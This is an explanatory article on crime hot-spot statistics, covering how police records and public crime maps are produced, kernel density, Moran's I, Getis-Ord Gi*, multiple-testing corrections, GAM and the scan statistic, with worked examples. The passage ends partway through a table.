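# Crime hot-spot statistics, automated exploration of crime data, and bias in predictions from police records

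## What does a crime map show, and how does an incident get onto it?

A crime map plots incidents from a police database at the places where the police believe they happened. Police use these maps to decide where to send patrols, and criminologists use them to study why some streets have so much more crime than others. The government opened a public street-level map of England and Wales at police.uk in February 2011, and *Estimating the effects of crime maps on house prices* (Zhang, Adepeju and Thomas, 2022) reports that more than 18 million visits an hour repeatedly crashed the site. Analysts also use this kind of record to test statistically for clusters, search for patterns with software, and forecast where the next incidents will appear.

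All of this work starts from a database of incidents. An incident enters it only if somebody noticed it and the police recorded it, and how that happens differs greatly between types of crime.

### A burglary and a drug arrest

Suppose a couple leave home at eight on a Friday morning and return at six on Sunday evening to find that someone has forced the back door and taken a laptop. The burglary is an actual crime, but it becomes a reported incident only when one of them phones the police. They have a practical reason to call, since they will probably want to claim on their insurance. Quinn, Cooke and Monaghan (2019), in *An exploration of the progress of open crime data*, point out that victims of domestic violence or sexual assault have no such incentive, and that the police are less likely to hear of those offences.

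The call-taker in the control room opens a log, which is not yet a crime record. *Does darkness increase the risk of certain types of crime?* describes the next steps in South Yorkshire. The operator or the officer who visits the house submits the crime. A Force Crime Bureau inside the control room enters it in the force's crime system, and an officer takes on the investigation. Staff must judge, on the balance of probability, whether a crime took place. National counting rules then determine which offence it was and how many to count. Since 2002, according to *Conflicting trends in violent crime measured by police recorded crime*, forces in England and Wales have counted one crime per victim report.

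Police decisions about how to record reports affect the crime totals. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found* says that regular outside audits, which resumed in 2014, led forces to record reports more accurately, and that this contributed to the rise in recorded crime between 2015 and 2020.

The row also needs a time, and nobody knows when the burglar came. *Predictive Crime Mapping*, a study of 5,862 residential burglaries in a large British city, lists what the police held on each: coordinates to the nearest metre, the date of the report, and the start and end of the window in which the crime could have happened. For the couple's burglary, the window is 58 hours long. The study dated every burglary to the start of its window, the earliest moment anyone could have prevented it. Using the end instead made no statistically detectable difference to its forecasts. Another technique,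 aoristic analysis, spreads the incident evenly over the window, so each of the 58 hours receives 1/58 of a burglary. The choice of method matters more for finding out whether burglars in the area work at night than for forecasting weekly totals.

The drug arrest happens on the Saturday night, when two officers patrolling near a nightclub a few streets away stop a man, search him and find cannabis. Nobody phoned the police, so this is a discovered incident, which has a row in the database because officers were there to find it. Its data are better than the burglary's in almost every field, since the officers know the time to the minute and the place to within a few metres. The arrest also leaves a record in the custody system. *About data.police.uk*, the documentation for the public data, describes this stage along with control-room logs and crime records. The database has no record of the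 people carrying cannabis that night on streets with no patrol.

A little notation separates the quantities. Let A be the number of actual incidents of some kind in an area and R the number of recorded ones. For crimes that victims report,

R = A × r × c,

where r is the reporting rate and c is the share of reports that the police go on to record. For crimes that officers discover,

R = A × d,

where d is the chance that officers come across an incident and record it. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries, the police record 90% of reports in both, and residents report 80% of burglaries in one district and 50% in the other. The map will have 72 burglaries in the first and 45 in the second. Suppose also that 1,000 people in each district carry cannabis, and that patrols find 1% of them in one and 4% in the other. The map will have 10 drug offences and 40, with no difference in behaviour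 at all. The police control d far more directly than r, because d rises with the number of officers on the street and with how many people they search.

The two kinds overlap somewhat. A neighbour may phone about a dealer, and a patrol may catch a burglar climbing through a window. The finished map shows both incidents only as dots.

### From an address to a dot

Geocoding turns a written location into coordinates. Software looks up "42 Mill Lane" in a list of addresses and returns the position of the house. This works well for a burglary, which happens at an address, but less well for a robbery "near the park" or a theft that the victim noticed only on getting home. *About data.police.uk* puts geocoding accuracy at between 60% and 97%. Zhang and colleagues note that when the location is unclear, officers often log the crime at a police station, which then appears to have more crime than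 it does. The British Transport Police have a similar difficulty with offences on moving trains and buses, and Quinn and colleagues report that the public map places these at the end of the journey. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025), a study of serious crime in Chicago, discarded 85,695 entries with missing values.

Police analysts work with the coordinates produced by this step, while everyone else gets coordinates that the publisher has deliberately moved so that nobody can trace a burglary or a sexual assault to a particular home. *Modeling Spatially Obfuscated Street-Crime Data using Log-Gaussian Cox Processes on Metric Graphs* (Jiang and Bolin, 2026) describes the British method, which uses a fixed list of "snap points" first drawn up in 2012 and refreshed in 2022. Quinn and colleagues report that the list has more than 750,000 points.

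The makers of the list of snap points began with the centre point of every road and added parks, shopping centres and other public places. They then counted the postal addresses in each point's catchment, the area closer to it than to any other point. They kept only points whose catchment held no addresses or at least eight, and the police forces reviewed these. When a force uploads a crime, the system replaces the true coordinates with those of the nearest snap point. If that point is more than 20 kilometres away, the system sets the coordinates to zero and the crime does not appear on the map.

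The map therefore shows the couple's burglary at the middle of their street, and the cannabis arrest at whichever point serves the nightclub, along with every other incident nearby. The public file also reduces the date to a month and the offence to a broad category such as "Burglary" or "Drugs". Other cities blur locations differently. Los Angeles gives addresses to the nearest hundred block, San Francisco moves incidents to a nearby intersection, and Chicago shifts each one at random within its block, which is about 200 metres on a side.

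The Oxford Internet Institute's *Problem Points on new UK Police Maps* (2011) pointed out on the day the British site opened that a house beside a map point can seem to have crimes that took place elsewhere. Tompson, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *UK open source crime data*, measured the error by comparing one large metropolitan force's own records with the public version, for five types of crime and at four levels of geography. As Zhang and colleagues summarise the result, the public count differed substantially from the police count in 80% of postcodes, and the error grew as the areas got smaller. A British postcode often covers only a stretch of one street. The comparison covers a single force, so the 80% may not hold in the countryside, where map points are further apart.

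Moving a dot changes a count only if the dot crosses a boundary, so blurring locations affects small areas more than large ones. If the blurring moves every incident 50 metres in a random direction over a grid of square cells, about 56% of incidents land in the wrong cell when cells are 100 metres wide, and about 24% when they are 250 metres wide. The usual unit in British research is the Lower Layer Super Output Area (LSOA), a census area of at least 1,000 residents. In London it averages about 0.33 square kilometres, according to *Disentangling the impacts of collective mobility of residents and non-residents*, and about 11% of incidents would land in the wrong cell if cells were squares of that size. Real snap points distort counts more than random movement does, because they send all the incidents in a catchment to the same spot, so one side of a boundary gains all the incidents the other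 side loses.

Jiang and Bolin show that an analyst can allow for the blurring. They built three models of three years of public records for the City of London, a network of 8,230 street segments. The first treated the published points as exact, the second spread each point's crimes over the surrounding ground, and the third spread them along the surrounding streets. The street model fitted best for all four crimes they tried: theft from the person, robbery, drugs and bicycle theft.

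### Why analysts look at small places

The loss of detail matters because most of the evidence suggests that crime varies mainly within districts. Sherman, Gartin and Buerger (1989) found that roughly 3% of the addresses in Minneapolis generated about 50% of all calls to the police. Weisburd (2015) later proposed a "law" of crime concentration, under which a small share of addresses, street corners or street blocks accounts for a large share of a city's crime. *Detecting hot spots and repeats*, a chapter of an online textbook on crime mapping, reviews this literature and reports that Steenbeek and Weisburd (2016) attributed between 58% and 69% of the geographical variation in crime in The Hague to these very small units and very little to neighbourhoods. The chapter also cites Ramos and colleagues (2021) for a different view. Several studies have found that many high-crime places stay the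 same over the years.

Hot spots policing is attractive to police because a "bad neighbourhood" is mostly a few bad corners and many quiet streets, and a force can put officers on those corners.

The Minneapolis study counted calls, which include duplicates and many things that turn out not to be crimes. Crime also looks concentrated whenever there are fewer crimes than places. If 1,000 burglaries strike 1,000 different homes in a town of 10,000 homes, then 10% of homes have all the burglaries and 5% have half of them, even if the burglars chose at random. A concentration figure is therefore informative only when compared with the figure expected by chance, and the comparison matters most for rare crimes and very small places.

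### What "hot spot" can mean

In slides on a British project called Concentrations of Crime, Davies lists the spatial unit, such as a grid cell or a census area, among three choices that shape any hot-spot map. Another choice, which gets less attention, is how to define "hotter". Analysts use the term for at least three things, which can give completely different results. Here are three invented cells of equal size, in a city where burglars hit 15 of every 1,000 homes each year.

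| Cell | Burglaries in a year | Homes | Burglaries per 1,000 homes | Expected at the city rate | Chance of this many or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower blocks | 30 | 1,500 | 20 | 22.5 | about 7 in 100 |
| Terraced streets | 12 | 200 | 60 | 3 | about 7 in 100,000 |
| Edge of town | 2 | 20 | 100 | 0.3 | about 4 in 100 |

The tower blocks are the hot spot by count. A commander with one patrol car may reasonably send it there, since most burglaries happen there. Counts are comparable between cells only if the cells are the same size, so a count is implicitly a rate per unit of area, or per unit of street length where the units are streets.

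The edge of town ranks highest by rate. A rate is the count divided by the population at risk, which is the number of possible targets, such as homes for burglary, parked cars for car theft, or people present for pickpocketing. Householders can use it to judge their personal risk. When the population at risk is small, as it is here, a single incident can change the rate sharply, and one fewer burglary would have halved it.

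The terraced streets stand out by a wide margin when measured by statistical excess. The analyst multiplies the homes in each cell by the city rate to get an expected count, then calculates how often chance alone would produce the observed number. The last column assumes that burglaries occur independently of one another. The formal tests refine this comparison. The textbook chapter maps burglary counts on a grid of central Manchester, then warns that nothing in such a map makes any cell a "hot spot".

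The right denominator for a crime rate is often hard to find. Census counts of residents are easy to get and work fairly well for burglary, but a shopping street may have thousands of visitors and a few dozen residents, so dividing its thefts by its residents gives an absurdly high rate. Even when the denominator is residents, the rate depends on where the analyst draws the area's boundary. Libuy, Fitzsimons and Church, in *Describing the geographical linkage between the UK Millennium Cohort Study and crime*, counted public crime records in circles around the homes of about 10,600 children aged 11. They estimated the number of residents in each circle from the share of each LSOA's area that fell inside it. Over twelve months, the average was 169 crimes per 1,000 residents within 500 metres of home and 118 within 1,600 metres.

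### Three uses of the same map

At its simplest, a crime map shows how many crimes of a given type, such as burglaries, the police recorded last month, and where. A reader who knows how the records were made can allow for their flaws. Searching for patterns depends more on the quality of the data. An analyst or a program compares many combinations of place, hour and offence and picks out the unusual ones. Some of these may stand out because of how the police record or look for crime, such as a police station where badly located reports are placed, or a street where a drugs squad spent a busy fortnight.

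Forecasting goes further than mapping, because a police force may act on the result before anyone has checked it. A model fitted to past records estimates where the next records will appear. For burglary, where most records begin with a victim's report, that is a fair guide to where the next burglaries will be, provided that reporting rates are similar across the city. For cannabis possession, it is largely an estimate of where officers will next search people.

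## How do analysts tell a hot spot from chance?

Analysts usually start by smoothing the dots on a crime map into a surface with peaks where crimes are concentrated. They then need separate tests, which use crime counts in small areas, to find out whether the peaks could be due to chance. Many police maps show the smoothed surface without these tests.

### From dots to a surface

The usual smoothing method is kernel density estimation (KDE). The analyst lays a grid over the map, and the software places a small mound, the kernel, over every incident. Each mound is highest at the incident and slopes down to nothing at a set distance, which analysts call the bandwidth. At the centre of each cell, the software adds up the heights of all the mounds that reach it. Esri's *How Kernel Density works*, a guide from the company that makes the ArcGIS mapping program, describes a mound with a "quartic"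 shape, which gives this formula:

$$\hat f(s)=\sum_{d_i<h}\frac{3}{\pi h^2}\left(1-\frac{d_i^2}{h^2}\right)^2$$

The left side is the estimated density at a location s, in incidents per square kilometre. The bandwidth is h, and dᵢ is the distance from s to incident i. The sum covers only incidents closer than h. The factor in front gives each mound a volume of one, so the total volume under the surface equals the number of incidents on the map.

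Suppose four burglaries lie 0, 100, 150 and 300 metres from the centre of a cell. With a bandwidth of 200 metres, the squared brackets for the first three are 1, 0.56 and 0.19, and the fourth burglary is too far away to count. The brackets add up to 1.75, and multiplying by the factor in front, 23.9, gives an estimate of about 42 burglaries per square kilometre. With a bandwidth of 400 metres, the brackets are 1, 0.88, 0.74 and 0.19. They add up to 2.81, but the factor drops to 5.97, so the estimate falls to about 17.

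Doubling the bandwidth cuts the height of each incident's mound to a quarter and spreads it over four times the area. This lowers sharp peaks in the density estimate and raises the values around them. For example, the estimated density 300 metres from a lone burglary rises from zero to 1.1 per square kilometre. Where incidents are spread evenly, the average density stays the same, because four times as many mounds reach each cell.

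The bandwidth largely determines what the map looks like, and there is no agreed way to choose it. In *Kernel Density Interpolation*, a chapter of the manual for the free program CrimeStat, Levine mapped 1996 crime data from Baltimore County with bandwidths of half a mile, one mile and two miles. The narrowest gave many small peaks, the widest smoothed too much away, and Levine tentatively preferred the middle one. By default, CrimeStat uses an adaptive bandwidth, which widens at each cell until it takes in at least 100 incidents. Levine advises experimenting and picking the version that fits the experience of officers who work the area. Officers may use a map chosen this way, but its agreement with their beliefs is not evidence that those beliefs are right.

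Analysts can also use the data to choose bandwidths, as Hu, Wang and colleagues (2018) did for residential burglaries in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, in *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping*. They left out one burglary, estimated the density at its place and date from all the others, and repeated this for every burglary. Then they chose the bandwidths that made the omitted burglaries most likely. If they had included each burglary in the estimate at its own place and date, the best bandwidth would always have been zero. The chosen bandwidths were 360 metres in one direction on the map, 702 metres in the other and 22 days in time. A single round kernel would have missed the difference between the two directions, which may come from the city's layout and road network.

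The other settings matter less, or at least there is less agreement that they matter. In *Kernel density estimation and hotspot mapping*, Hart and Zandbergen (2014) found that cell size, which sets how finely the software samples the surface, had little or no effect on how well maps predicted later crime. Bandwidth had some effect, and the interpolation method, which in CrimeStat means the shape of the kernel, had a considerable effect. Levine, however, describes the differences between kernel shapes as small.

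### A peak on any map

KDE produces peaks even when there are no real hot spots. If a town of 50 square kilometres has 500 burglaries a year at completely random locations, the true density is 10 per square kilometre everywhere. With a bandwidth of 300 metres, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 80% of that average, and the highest peaks will be several times the average. Doubling the bandwidth halves the random variation to about 40%, but it also blurs any real hot spot that is only a block wide.

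Colouring makes matters worse because analysts often shade the top 20% of cells, which produces hot spots on every map, including that of the random town. CrimeStat does not test its density surfaces for statistical significance, and Levine complains that too many users treat the peaks as evidence even when there are very few incidents.

KDE's smoothing also assigns risk to places that have none. In Houston, vehicle thefts from the parking lots of a commercial area made the residential streets next door look risky on a KDE map. Levine also recalls a dangerous bus stop in Hollywood where all the crime happened on one corner of an intersection, but a KDE map would have coloured all four corners. He recommends KDE for an overview of a whole city or county and prefers other techniques for single blocks.

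### Does crime cluster at all?

A global test produces a single result for the whole map. The simplest is the nearest-neighbour index, which is the average distance from each incident to the closest other incident, divided by the average expected if incidents were scattered at random. For n incidents in an area A, the expected average is about 0.5 × √(A/n), which is 250 metres for 400 burglaries in 100 square kilometres. If the observed average is 150 metres, the index is 0.6, and anything below 1 suggests clustering. Chance would typically move the average by only about 6.5 metres either way, so it is very unlikely to explain a gap of 100 metres.

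Published data can easily make the nearest neighbour index misleading. British snap points place many incidents at identical coordinates, so the distance to the nearest neighbour is zero and the index shows strong clustering even if the real addresses were well spread out.

Moran's I works on counts in areas. It measures whether areas with high counts tend to have neighbours with high counts:

$$I=\frac{n}{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

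Here x is the count in a cell, x̄ is the average count, n is the number of cells, and the weight w is 1 if cells i and j are neighbours and 0 if they are not. When two neighbours are both above average, or both below, the product of their deviations from the average is positive, which raises I. If counts fell on the map at random, the expected value of I would be −1/(n − 1), which is close to zero when there are many cells.

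This invented grid has 50 incidents in 25 cells:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| **3** | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| **4** | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| **5** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If cells that touch at an edge or a corner are neighbours, Moran's I is 0.22. Random shuffling of the 25 counts would give −0.04 on average with a standard deviation of 0.10, so 0.22 is about two and a half standard deviations above that average. If only cells that share an edge are neighbours, the same counts give an I of 0.47.

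A global test does not locate hot spots, so a patrol commander learns little from either figure. *Detecting hot spots and repeats* quotes the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe's remark that a global Moran's I "simply explains what most criminal justice students learn in their earliest classes", namely that crime clusters.

### Which cells are hot?

Local tests score each cell. Local Moran's I, which Luc Anselin introduced in 1995, multiplies a cell's difference from the average count by the average difference of its neighbours. Significant cells fall into four groups. High cells with high neighbours are hot spots, and low cells with low neighbours are cold spots. The two mixed groups are outliers, such as a quiet block in a busy district.

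The Getis-Ord statistic Gi*, which Arthur Getis and Keith Ord developed in the early 1990s, adds up the counts in a cell and its neighbours and compares the total with what an average neighbourhood of that size would hold. Unlike local Moran's I, it has no separate category for outliers, so it can label a low-count cell a hot spot because its neighbours have high counts. *Getis-Ord Statistics*, a chapter on the free program GeoDa, shows the effect in data from Oaxaca, Mexico. Both tests found the same 117 significant locations. Gi* labelled 54 of them hot spots, while local Moran's I classed 42 of those as hot spots and the other 12 as low places with high neighbours. The difference may not matter for patrol planning, since an officer sent to a quiet block will be next door to the busy ones. It does matter to an analyst studying why particular blocks have so much crime, because some blocks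 that Gi* labels hot spots have little crime themselves.

Esri's *How Hot Spot Analysis (Getis-Ord Gi\*) works* gives the formula in the form that most software uses:

$$G_i^{*}=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}x_j-\bar x\sum_j w_{ij}}{S\sqrt{\dfrac{n\sum_j w_{ij}^2-\left(\sum_j w_{ij}\right)^2}{n-1}}},\qquad S=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j x_j^2}{n}-\bar x^2}$$

The numerator is the neighbourhood's actual total minus its expected total. The denominator is the standard deviation the neighbourhood's total would have if the counts were shuffled at random over the map. Unlike the sums in Moran's I, these sums include the cell itself.

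The neighbourhood of C3, the grid's centre cell, is the block of nine cells with 4 incidents each, and every weight is 1.

1. The average count is 50 / 25 = 2.
2. The squared counts add up to 9 × 16 + 14 × 1 = 158. Dividing by 25 gives 6.32, subtracting 2² gives 2.32, and the square root is S = 1.523.
3. The neighbourhood holds 36 incidents. Nine average cells would hold 18, so the top line is 36 − 18 = 18.
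4. The weights add up to 9, and so do their squares. The fraction under the root is (25 × 9 − 9²) / 24 = 6, and its root is 2.449. The bottom line is 1.523 × 2.449 = 3.731.
5. Gi* = 18 / 3.731 = 4.82.

The neighbourhood of C3 has twice the crime of an average one, and the excess is 4.82 times as large as the typical variation from shuffling. This 4.82 is a z-score, which measures how unusual the excess is, and it does not mean "4.8 times as much crime". On a normal curve, a value this far from zero in either direction has a probability of about 1.4 in a million. The grid is small enough that the chance can also be counted directly. If the 4 in the centre cell stays in place and the other 24 counts are shuffled, the eight remaining 4s land on the eight surrounding cells in one of every 735,471 arrangements. Esri advises against using the test on fewer than 30 areas, so a real analysis would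 need a larger grid.

The other eight cells in the block also hold 4 incidents each, but they score much lower than the centre. C2, B3, D3 and C4, which share an edge with the centre, get 2.41. The corner cells get 0.80 or 0.54, because most of their neighbours lie outside the block. The usual cut-off for significance is a score near 2, so the map would show only five of the nine cells as hot, in the shape of a cross.

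### The software

Analysts use software to run these calculations for a city. CrimeStat, which Ned Levine's firm developed with money from the US National Institute of Justice, has more than 100 routines, including KDE, the nearest-neighbour index, Moran's I and both local tests. Many American police departments use it. ArcGIS, a commercial program, includes Gi* as a standard tool called Hot Spot Analysis, and the textbook chapter attributes part of the statistic's popularity in crime analysis to that tool. Researchers often use GeoDa or packages for the programming languages R and Python.

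Two programs can give different results for the same data. Bivand and Wong compared how CrimeStat, GeoDa, ArcGIS, R and Python's PySAL library calculate these statistics, and noted that the options and default settings may vary. One program may count the eight surrounding cells as neighbours, while another counts everything within a fixed distance. Analysts also handle empty cells differently. Esri suggests enlarging the cells or removing the empty ones when there are many zeros. The Manchester textbook keeps them, because a cell with no recorded burglaries is a real result. Removing them raises the average and limits the comparison to places with recorded crime. A hot-spot map is therefore hard to check without its settings.

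### Many tests at once

At a 5% significance level, about one test in 20 comes out positive when there is no real pattern. An analyst who tests each cell in a grid of 1,000 would therefore find about 50 hot or cold cells even if crime were completely random, and those cells would seem to need an explanation.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each cell in the grid of 1,000 then needs a probability of 0.00005 or less, which means a z-score of at least about 3.89 instead of 1.64 when testing only for hot spots. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm on the map below 5%, but it also discards many real hot spots.

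False discovery rate control is a compromise that limits the share of false alarms among the flagged cells. The software ranks the cells from the smallest probability to the largest and compares each probability with a limit equal to 5% times the cell's rank divided by the number of cells. On a grid of 1,000 cells, the limit is 0.00005 for the first cell, 0.0005 for the tenth and 0.005 for the hundredth. The software then finds the cell furthest down the ranking that meets its limit and flags it along with every cell above it. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged cells should be false alarms.

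*Detecting hot spots and repeats* shows how much correcting for multiple tests matters, using burglaries in central Manchester in 2017. On a grid of 522 cells, Gi* flagged 53 as hot with no correction, 15 with false discovery rate control and 10 with Bonferroni. Without correction, chance alone would be expected to give about 13 hot cells and 13 cold ones. No cells were flagged as cold. The lowest score was only −1.4, because counts of rare crimes cannot fall below zero but have a long tail of high values. The normal curve fits such data badly, so *Getis-Ord Statistics* recommends shuffling the real counts instead. With 999 shuffles, the smallest probability an analyst can obtain is 0.001, which is too coarse for a Bonferroni limit of 0.00005. The Oaxaca analysis used 99,999 shuffles.

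Neighbouring tests also overlap, because two adjacent cells share six of the nine counts in their neighbourhoods. False alarms therefore come in clumps that look like hot spots. A stricter version of false discovery rate control allows for any kind of overlap, and it left 12 significant cells in Manchester.

In the small grid, either correction leaves only the centre cell as a hot spot, although the incidents form a block of nine. A police force may prefer the looser rule if it will only send a passing patrol to each hot spot, because it can tolerate some false alarms, but it has reason to use the stricter one if it plans to install cameras or impose special powers there.

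### Change the units and the hot spots move

Someone has to choose the boundaries of the areas, and the results depend on that choice. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. The size of the areas matters because a hot street corner can go unnoticed inside a large, mostly quiet area. Their placement matters too. If 16 robberies happen around a point where four grid cells meet, each cell may get 4, but shifting the grid half a cell sideways and half a cell up can put all 16 in one.

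McKay (2018), in *Comparing Crime Hotspots at Different Areal Resolutions in Strathclyde*, measured how the size of the areas used to count crimes affects the results. McKay took a year of Strathclyde Police records from the west of Scotland, covering all crimes except sexual offences, and ran the same tests on counts for 19,886 output areas, the smallest census units, and for 2,963 data zones, which are groups of output areas. One hot spot in the south-east of the region was significant at the 99% confidence level with output areas but not significant at all with data zones.

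McKay compared whole maps using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two classifications agree completely and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The index was 0.145 between the Gi* maps for the two sets of units, and 0.75 between the Gi* and local Moran's I maps for data zones. The choice of units therefore affected the result far more than the choice between these two tests. The index somewhat exaggerates the practical difference, because it counts a change from 95% to 99% confidence as a disagreement. Both Gi* maps put the main concentration in the centre of Glasgow.

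An analyst can check whether a hot spot depends on the choice of grid by repeating the test with several cell sizes and shifted grids, and trusting the hot spots that persist. *Identifying the appropriate spatial resolution for the analysis of crime patterns* describes a more systematic approach, which divides an area into finer and finer grids and measures how similar two versions of the same point pattern are at each size. In tests on burglaries and thefts in Vancouver, the best size varied with the type of crime and the number of incidents, so a cell size that suits thefts from vehicles may be too fine for a rare crime.

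Analysts using Gi* must also choose the size of the neighbourhood. Esri recommends a fixed distance that gives each area about eight neighbours. Scan statistics use windows of many sizes, so analysts don't have to choose one.

### Crime is never completely random

All of these tests compare the map with a model in which location makes no difference. The nearest-neighbour index assumes that a burglary could happen anywhere in the area, including lakes and parks. Gi* assumes that any cell could have had any of the counts, even if one cell contains a tower block and another a cemetery. Real crime almost never fits such a model, so with enough incidents the tests will nearly always reject it, and the "hot spots" may just be the places with the most homes.

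Hu and colleagues built a more realistic comparison for Baton Rouge. They scattered simulated burglaries at random 1,000 times, but only on land zoned for housing, and calculated the density surface each time. A cell counted as hot if its real density was higher than in 95% of the simulations. With ordinary KDE, about 25% of the city passed this test. With ProMap, an older method in which each incident's weight drops steeply with distance, only about 11.5% passed, so the usual top-20% cutoff would have included a large area that failed. The simulation still treats all housing land alike, so a dense apartment complex can qualify as a hot spot just because it has more homes. The 95% threshold also applies to each cell separately, so some of the cells that passed are probably false alarms.

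Analysts can divide crime by the population at risk, so that an area doesn't stand out only because it has more potential targets. Levine did this for 14,853 vehicle thefts in Baltimore and the surrounding county, dividing a density surface of thefts by one of residents. Theft density peaked in the metropolitan centre, where most people live. Thefts per resident were still high there, but bands of high risk also ran outwards along the main roads. Levine suggests smoothing the population surface more heavily to avoid false spikes where few people live. Esri recommends running Gi* on a rate to find unexpected concentrations and on raw counts to allocate resources.

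Burglaries still cluster after analysts choose a good denominator. The Manchester textbook calculated how many burglaries each census area would have if every home in the city had the same risk. It then simulated that city 999 times, and none of the simulations was as uneven as the real one. Some of the difference reflects lasting features of places, such as easy access or houses that are empty in the daytime. Some of it arises because burglaries are not independent. If one gang broke into eight of the twelve homes on the terraced streets in the earlier example, the probability of 7 in 100,000 is far too small, because it assumes the eight break-ins were independent. Analysts can allow for this with a negative binomial model, which lets counts vary more than independent events would, and fewer areas are then statistically significant.

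None of these corrections accounts for how the records were produced. In the earlier cannabis possession example, Gi* would score the heavily patrolled district as a hot spot even if analysts divided the counts by the number of residents.

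## How can software search crime data without being told where to look?

Gi* and the other local tests need an analyst to draw the cells and choose a neighbourhood size. Several programs instead try many places and sizes themselves. They run thousands of tests, so each method needs a way to tell a real cluster from the strongest one that chance alone would produce across that many tests.

### Circles over the whole map

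Stan Openshaw and three colleagues introduced the first well-known program of this kind, the Geographical Analysis Machine (GAM), in 1987. They built it to look for clusters of disease. The first runs, on leukaemia cases in northern England, took more than a month of computing time on a mainframe, and GAM became known for finding a cancer cluster on Tyneside that nobody had noticed. Openshaw, Turton and colleagues, in *Putting the Geographical Analysis Machine on the Internet*, describe the later version, GAM/K, which works like this:

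1. The analyst supplies the number of incidents and the population at risk for each point or small area.
2. The program picks a small starting radius and lays a grid over the map, fine enough that circles of that radius around neighbouring grid points overlap.
3. For each circle, it counts the incidents and the population at risk, and calculates how likely chance is to produce that many incidents.
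4. It keeps the circle if the result is significant and discards it otherwise.
5. It increases the radius and covers the whole map again, until it reaches the largest radius.
6. It turns the excess incidents in each significant circle into a mound as wide as the circle, and adds the mounds into one surface.

Suppose a circle contains 400 homes in the city from the earlier example, where burglars hit 15 of every 1,000 homes a year. The expected number of burglaries is 6. If the police recorded 14, the probability of that many or more is about 4 in 1,000. With a cut-off of 1 in 100, the program keeps the circle and adds a mound for the 8 extra burglaries. The highest peaks form where many significant circles of different sizes overlap.

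Statisticians objected to the number of tests. In a city 10 kilometres square, using circles with a 500-metre radius and centres 100 metres apart means about 10,000 tests, and a cut-off of 1 in 100 lets through up to 100 of them by chance. The circles also overlap, with each point in the city lying inside about 79 of them, so one chance clump of burglaries can make dozens of circles significant and produce a large peak. The software then tests the same burglaries again at the next radius.

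Openshaw and colleagues replied that human analysts are no better off, because anyone who looks at a map and then tests the suspicious part has already searched the whole map by eye. GAM at least searches every place in the same way. Their argument is a fair criticism of ordinary practice, but it does not make GAM's probabilities correct. They also argued that the smoothed surface filters out false alarms, because it adds up evidence from circles of many sizes.

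Some evidence supports the second reply. In the late 1980s the International Agency for Research on Cancer commissioned a comparison in which eight research groups each applied their preferred method to 50 synthetic datasets without being told where the clusters were. The results came out in 1996, more than five years late. Openshaw and colleagues report that GAM/K was best or joint best, both at telling whether a dataset had clusters and at finding them. However, they developed GAM themselves, and the data imitated rare cancers, which are much sparser than burglaries. The comparison is good evidence that GAM's peaks tend to be in the right places, but it does not give a false-alarm rate for a crime map.

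An analyst can estimate that rate by running GAM on 500 or 1,000 randomised maps and seeing how high the peaks get. Openshaw and colleagues thought this worth doing only for rare diseases with weak clustering, probably in part because of the computing time. They had cut a run on British census data from an estimated nine days to 714 seconds, but 1,000 runs at that speed would still have taken more than a week.

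### GAM on crime data

Openshaw and colleagues also ran GAM on crimes in the outlying counties of an unnamed US city, using data from the US Department of Justice. For residential burglary, with residents as the population at risk, GAM found two large hot spots. One was on a narrow projection at the edge of the study area. Circles there may have included crimes from the edge zones but missed people who lived just outside the study area, which would create a false excess.

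GAM found two hot spots for street crime when the researchers used the number of residents as the measure of the population at risk, but only one, in the south-west, when they used the length of street in each area. Neither figure measures how many people are out on the street to be robbed. The program tried every location and a range of sizes, but a person still had to choose the population at risk.

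The developers of GAM/K wanted users to make the final judgement. An earlier version used a simple expert system to interpret the surface, but they replaced it with visual inspection by the user. They advised users to concentrate on the highest peaks and to compare the results with some random maps. They also warned that many hot spots come from flaws in the data, writing that "no machine based procedure can at present detect 'bad data' for you". They feared that full automation would completely hide these false clusters from the user.

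In *Putting the Geographical Analysis Machine on the Internet Revisited*, Turton and Turner (2011) rebuilt GAM as open-source software, reproduced the Tyneside cluster, and then ran the software on the newly released public crime data for England and Wales. They compared burglaries with the number of homes, and robberies and antisocial behaviour with the number of residents, to show where crime was unusual and not just frequent.

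Turton and Turner presented the maps mainly to show that the code worked, and the denominators came from the 2001 census, ten years before the crimes. An estate built in 2005 would have burglaries but few or no homes in such data, so it could look like a severe hot spot. They also suggested using an earlier count of the same crime as the denominator, which makes GAM search for places where crime has risen. This avoids needing population figures, but in quiet places a rise from one crime to two looks as steep as a rise from 10 to 20.

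### One test for the whole search

In 1997 the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff published the spatial scan statistic, a different answer to the multiple-testing problem, and he released a program called SaTScan to calculate it. Like GAM, it tries circles of many sizes all over the map. Turton and Turner describe circles that start at each population point and grow, one neighbouring point at a time, until they include up to half of the total population at risk. The scan statistic then finds the most extreme circle on the map and calculates how often the most extreme circle on a random map would be at least as extreme, instead of testing each circle separately.

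To compare circles of different sizes, the program gives each one a score, the log-likelihood ratio:

$$\mathrm{LLR}=c\,\ln\frac{c}{E}+(C-c)\,\ln\frac{C-c}{C-E}$$

Here C is the number of incidents on the whole map, c is the number in the window, and E is the number expected there if every home had the same risk. The score measures how much better a model with separate rates inside and outside the window fits the data than a model with a single rate everywhere. In a search for hot spots, windows with fewer incidents than expected score zero.

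Suppose police recorded 200 burglaries across the map. A window with 5% of the homes has an expected count of 10, but police recorded 25 there.

1. The first term is 25 × ln(25/10) = 22.9.
2. The second term is 175 × ln(175/190) = −14.4.
3. The LLR is 22.9 − 14.4 = 8.5.

An LLR of 8.5 means that the data are about 5,000 times as likely under the model with two rates as under the model with one. The score balances the size of the excess against the number of incidents behind it, as these three windows on the same map show:

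| Expected | Found | Found ÷ expected | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 25 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
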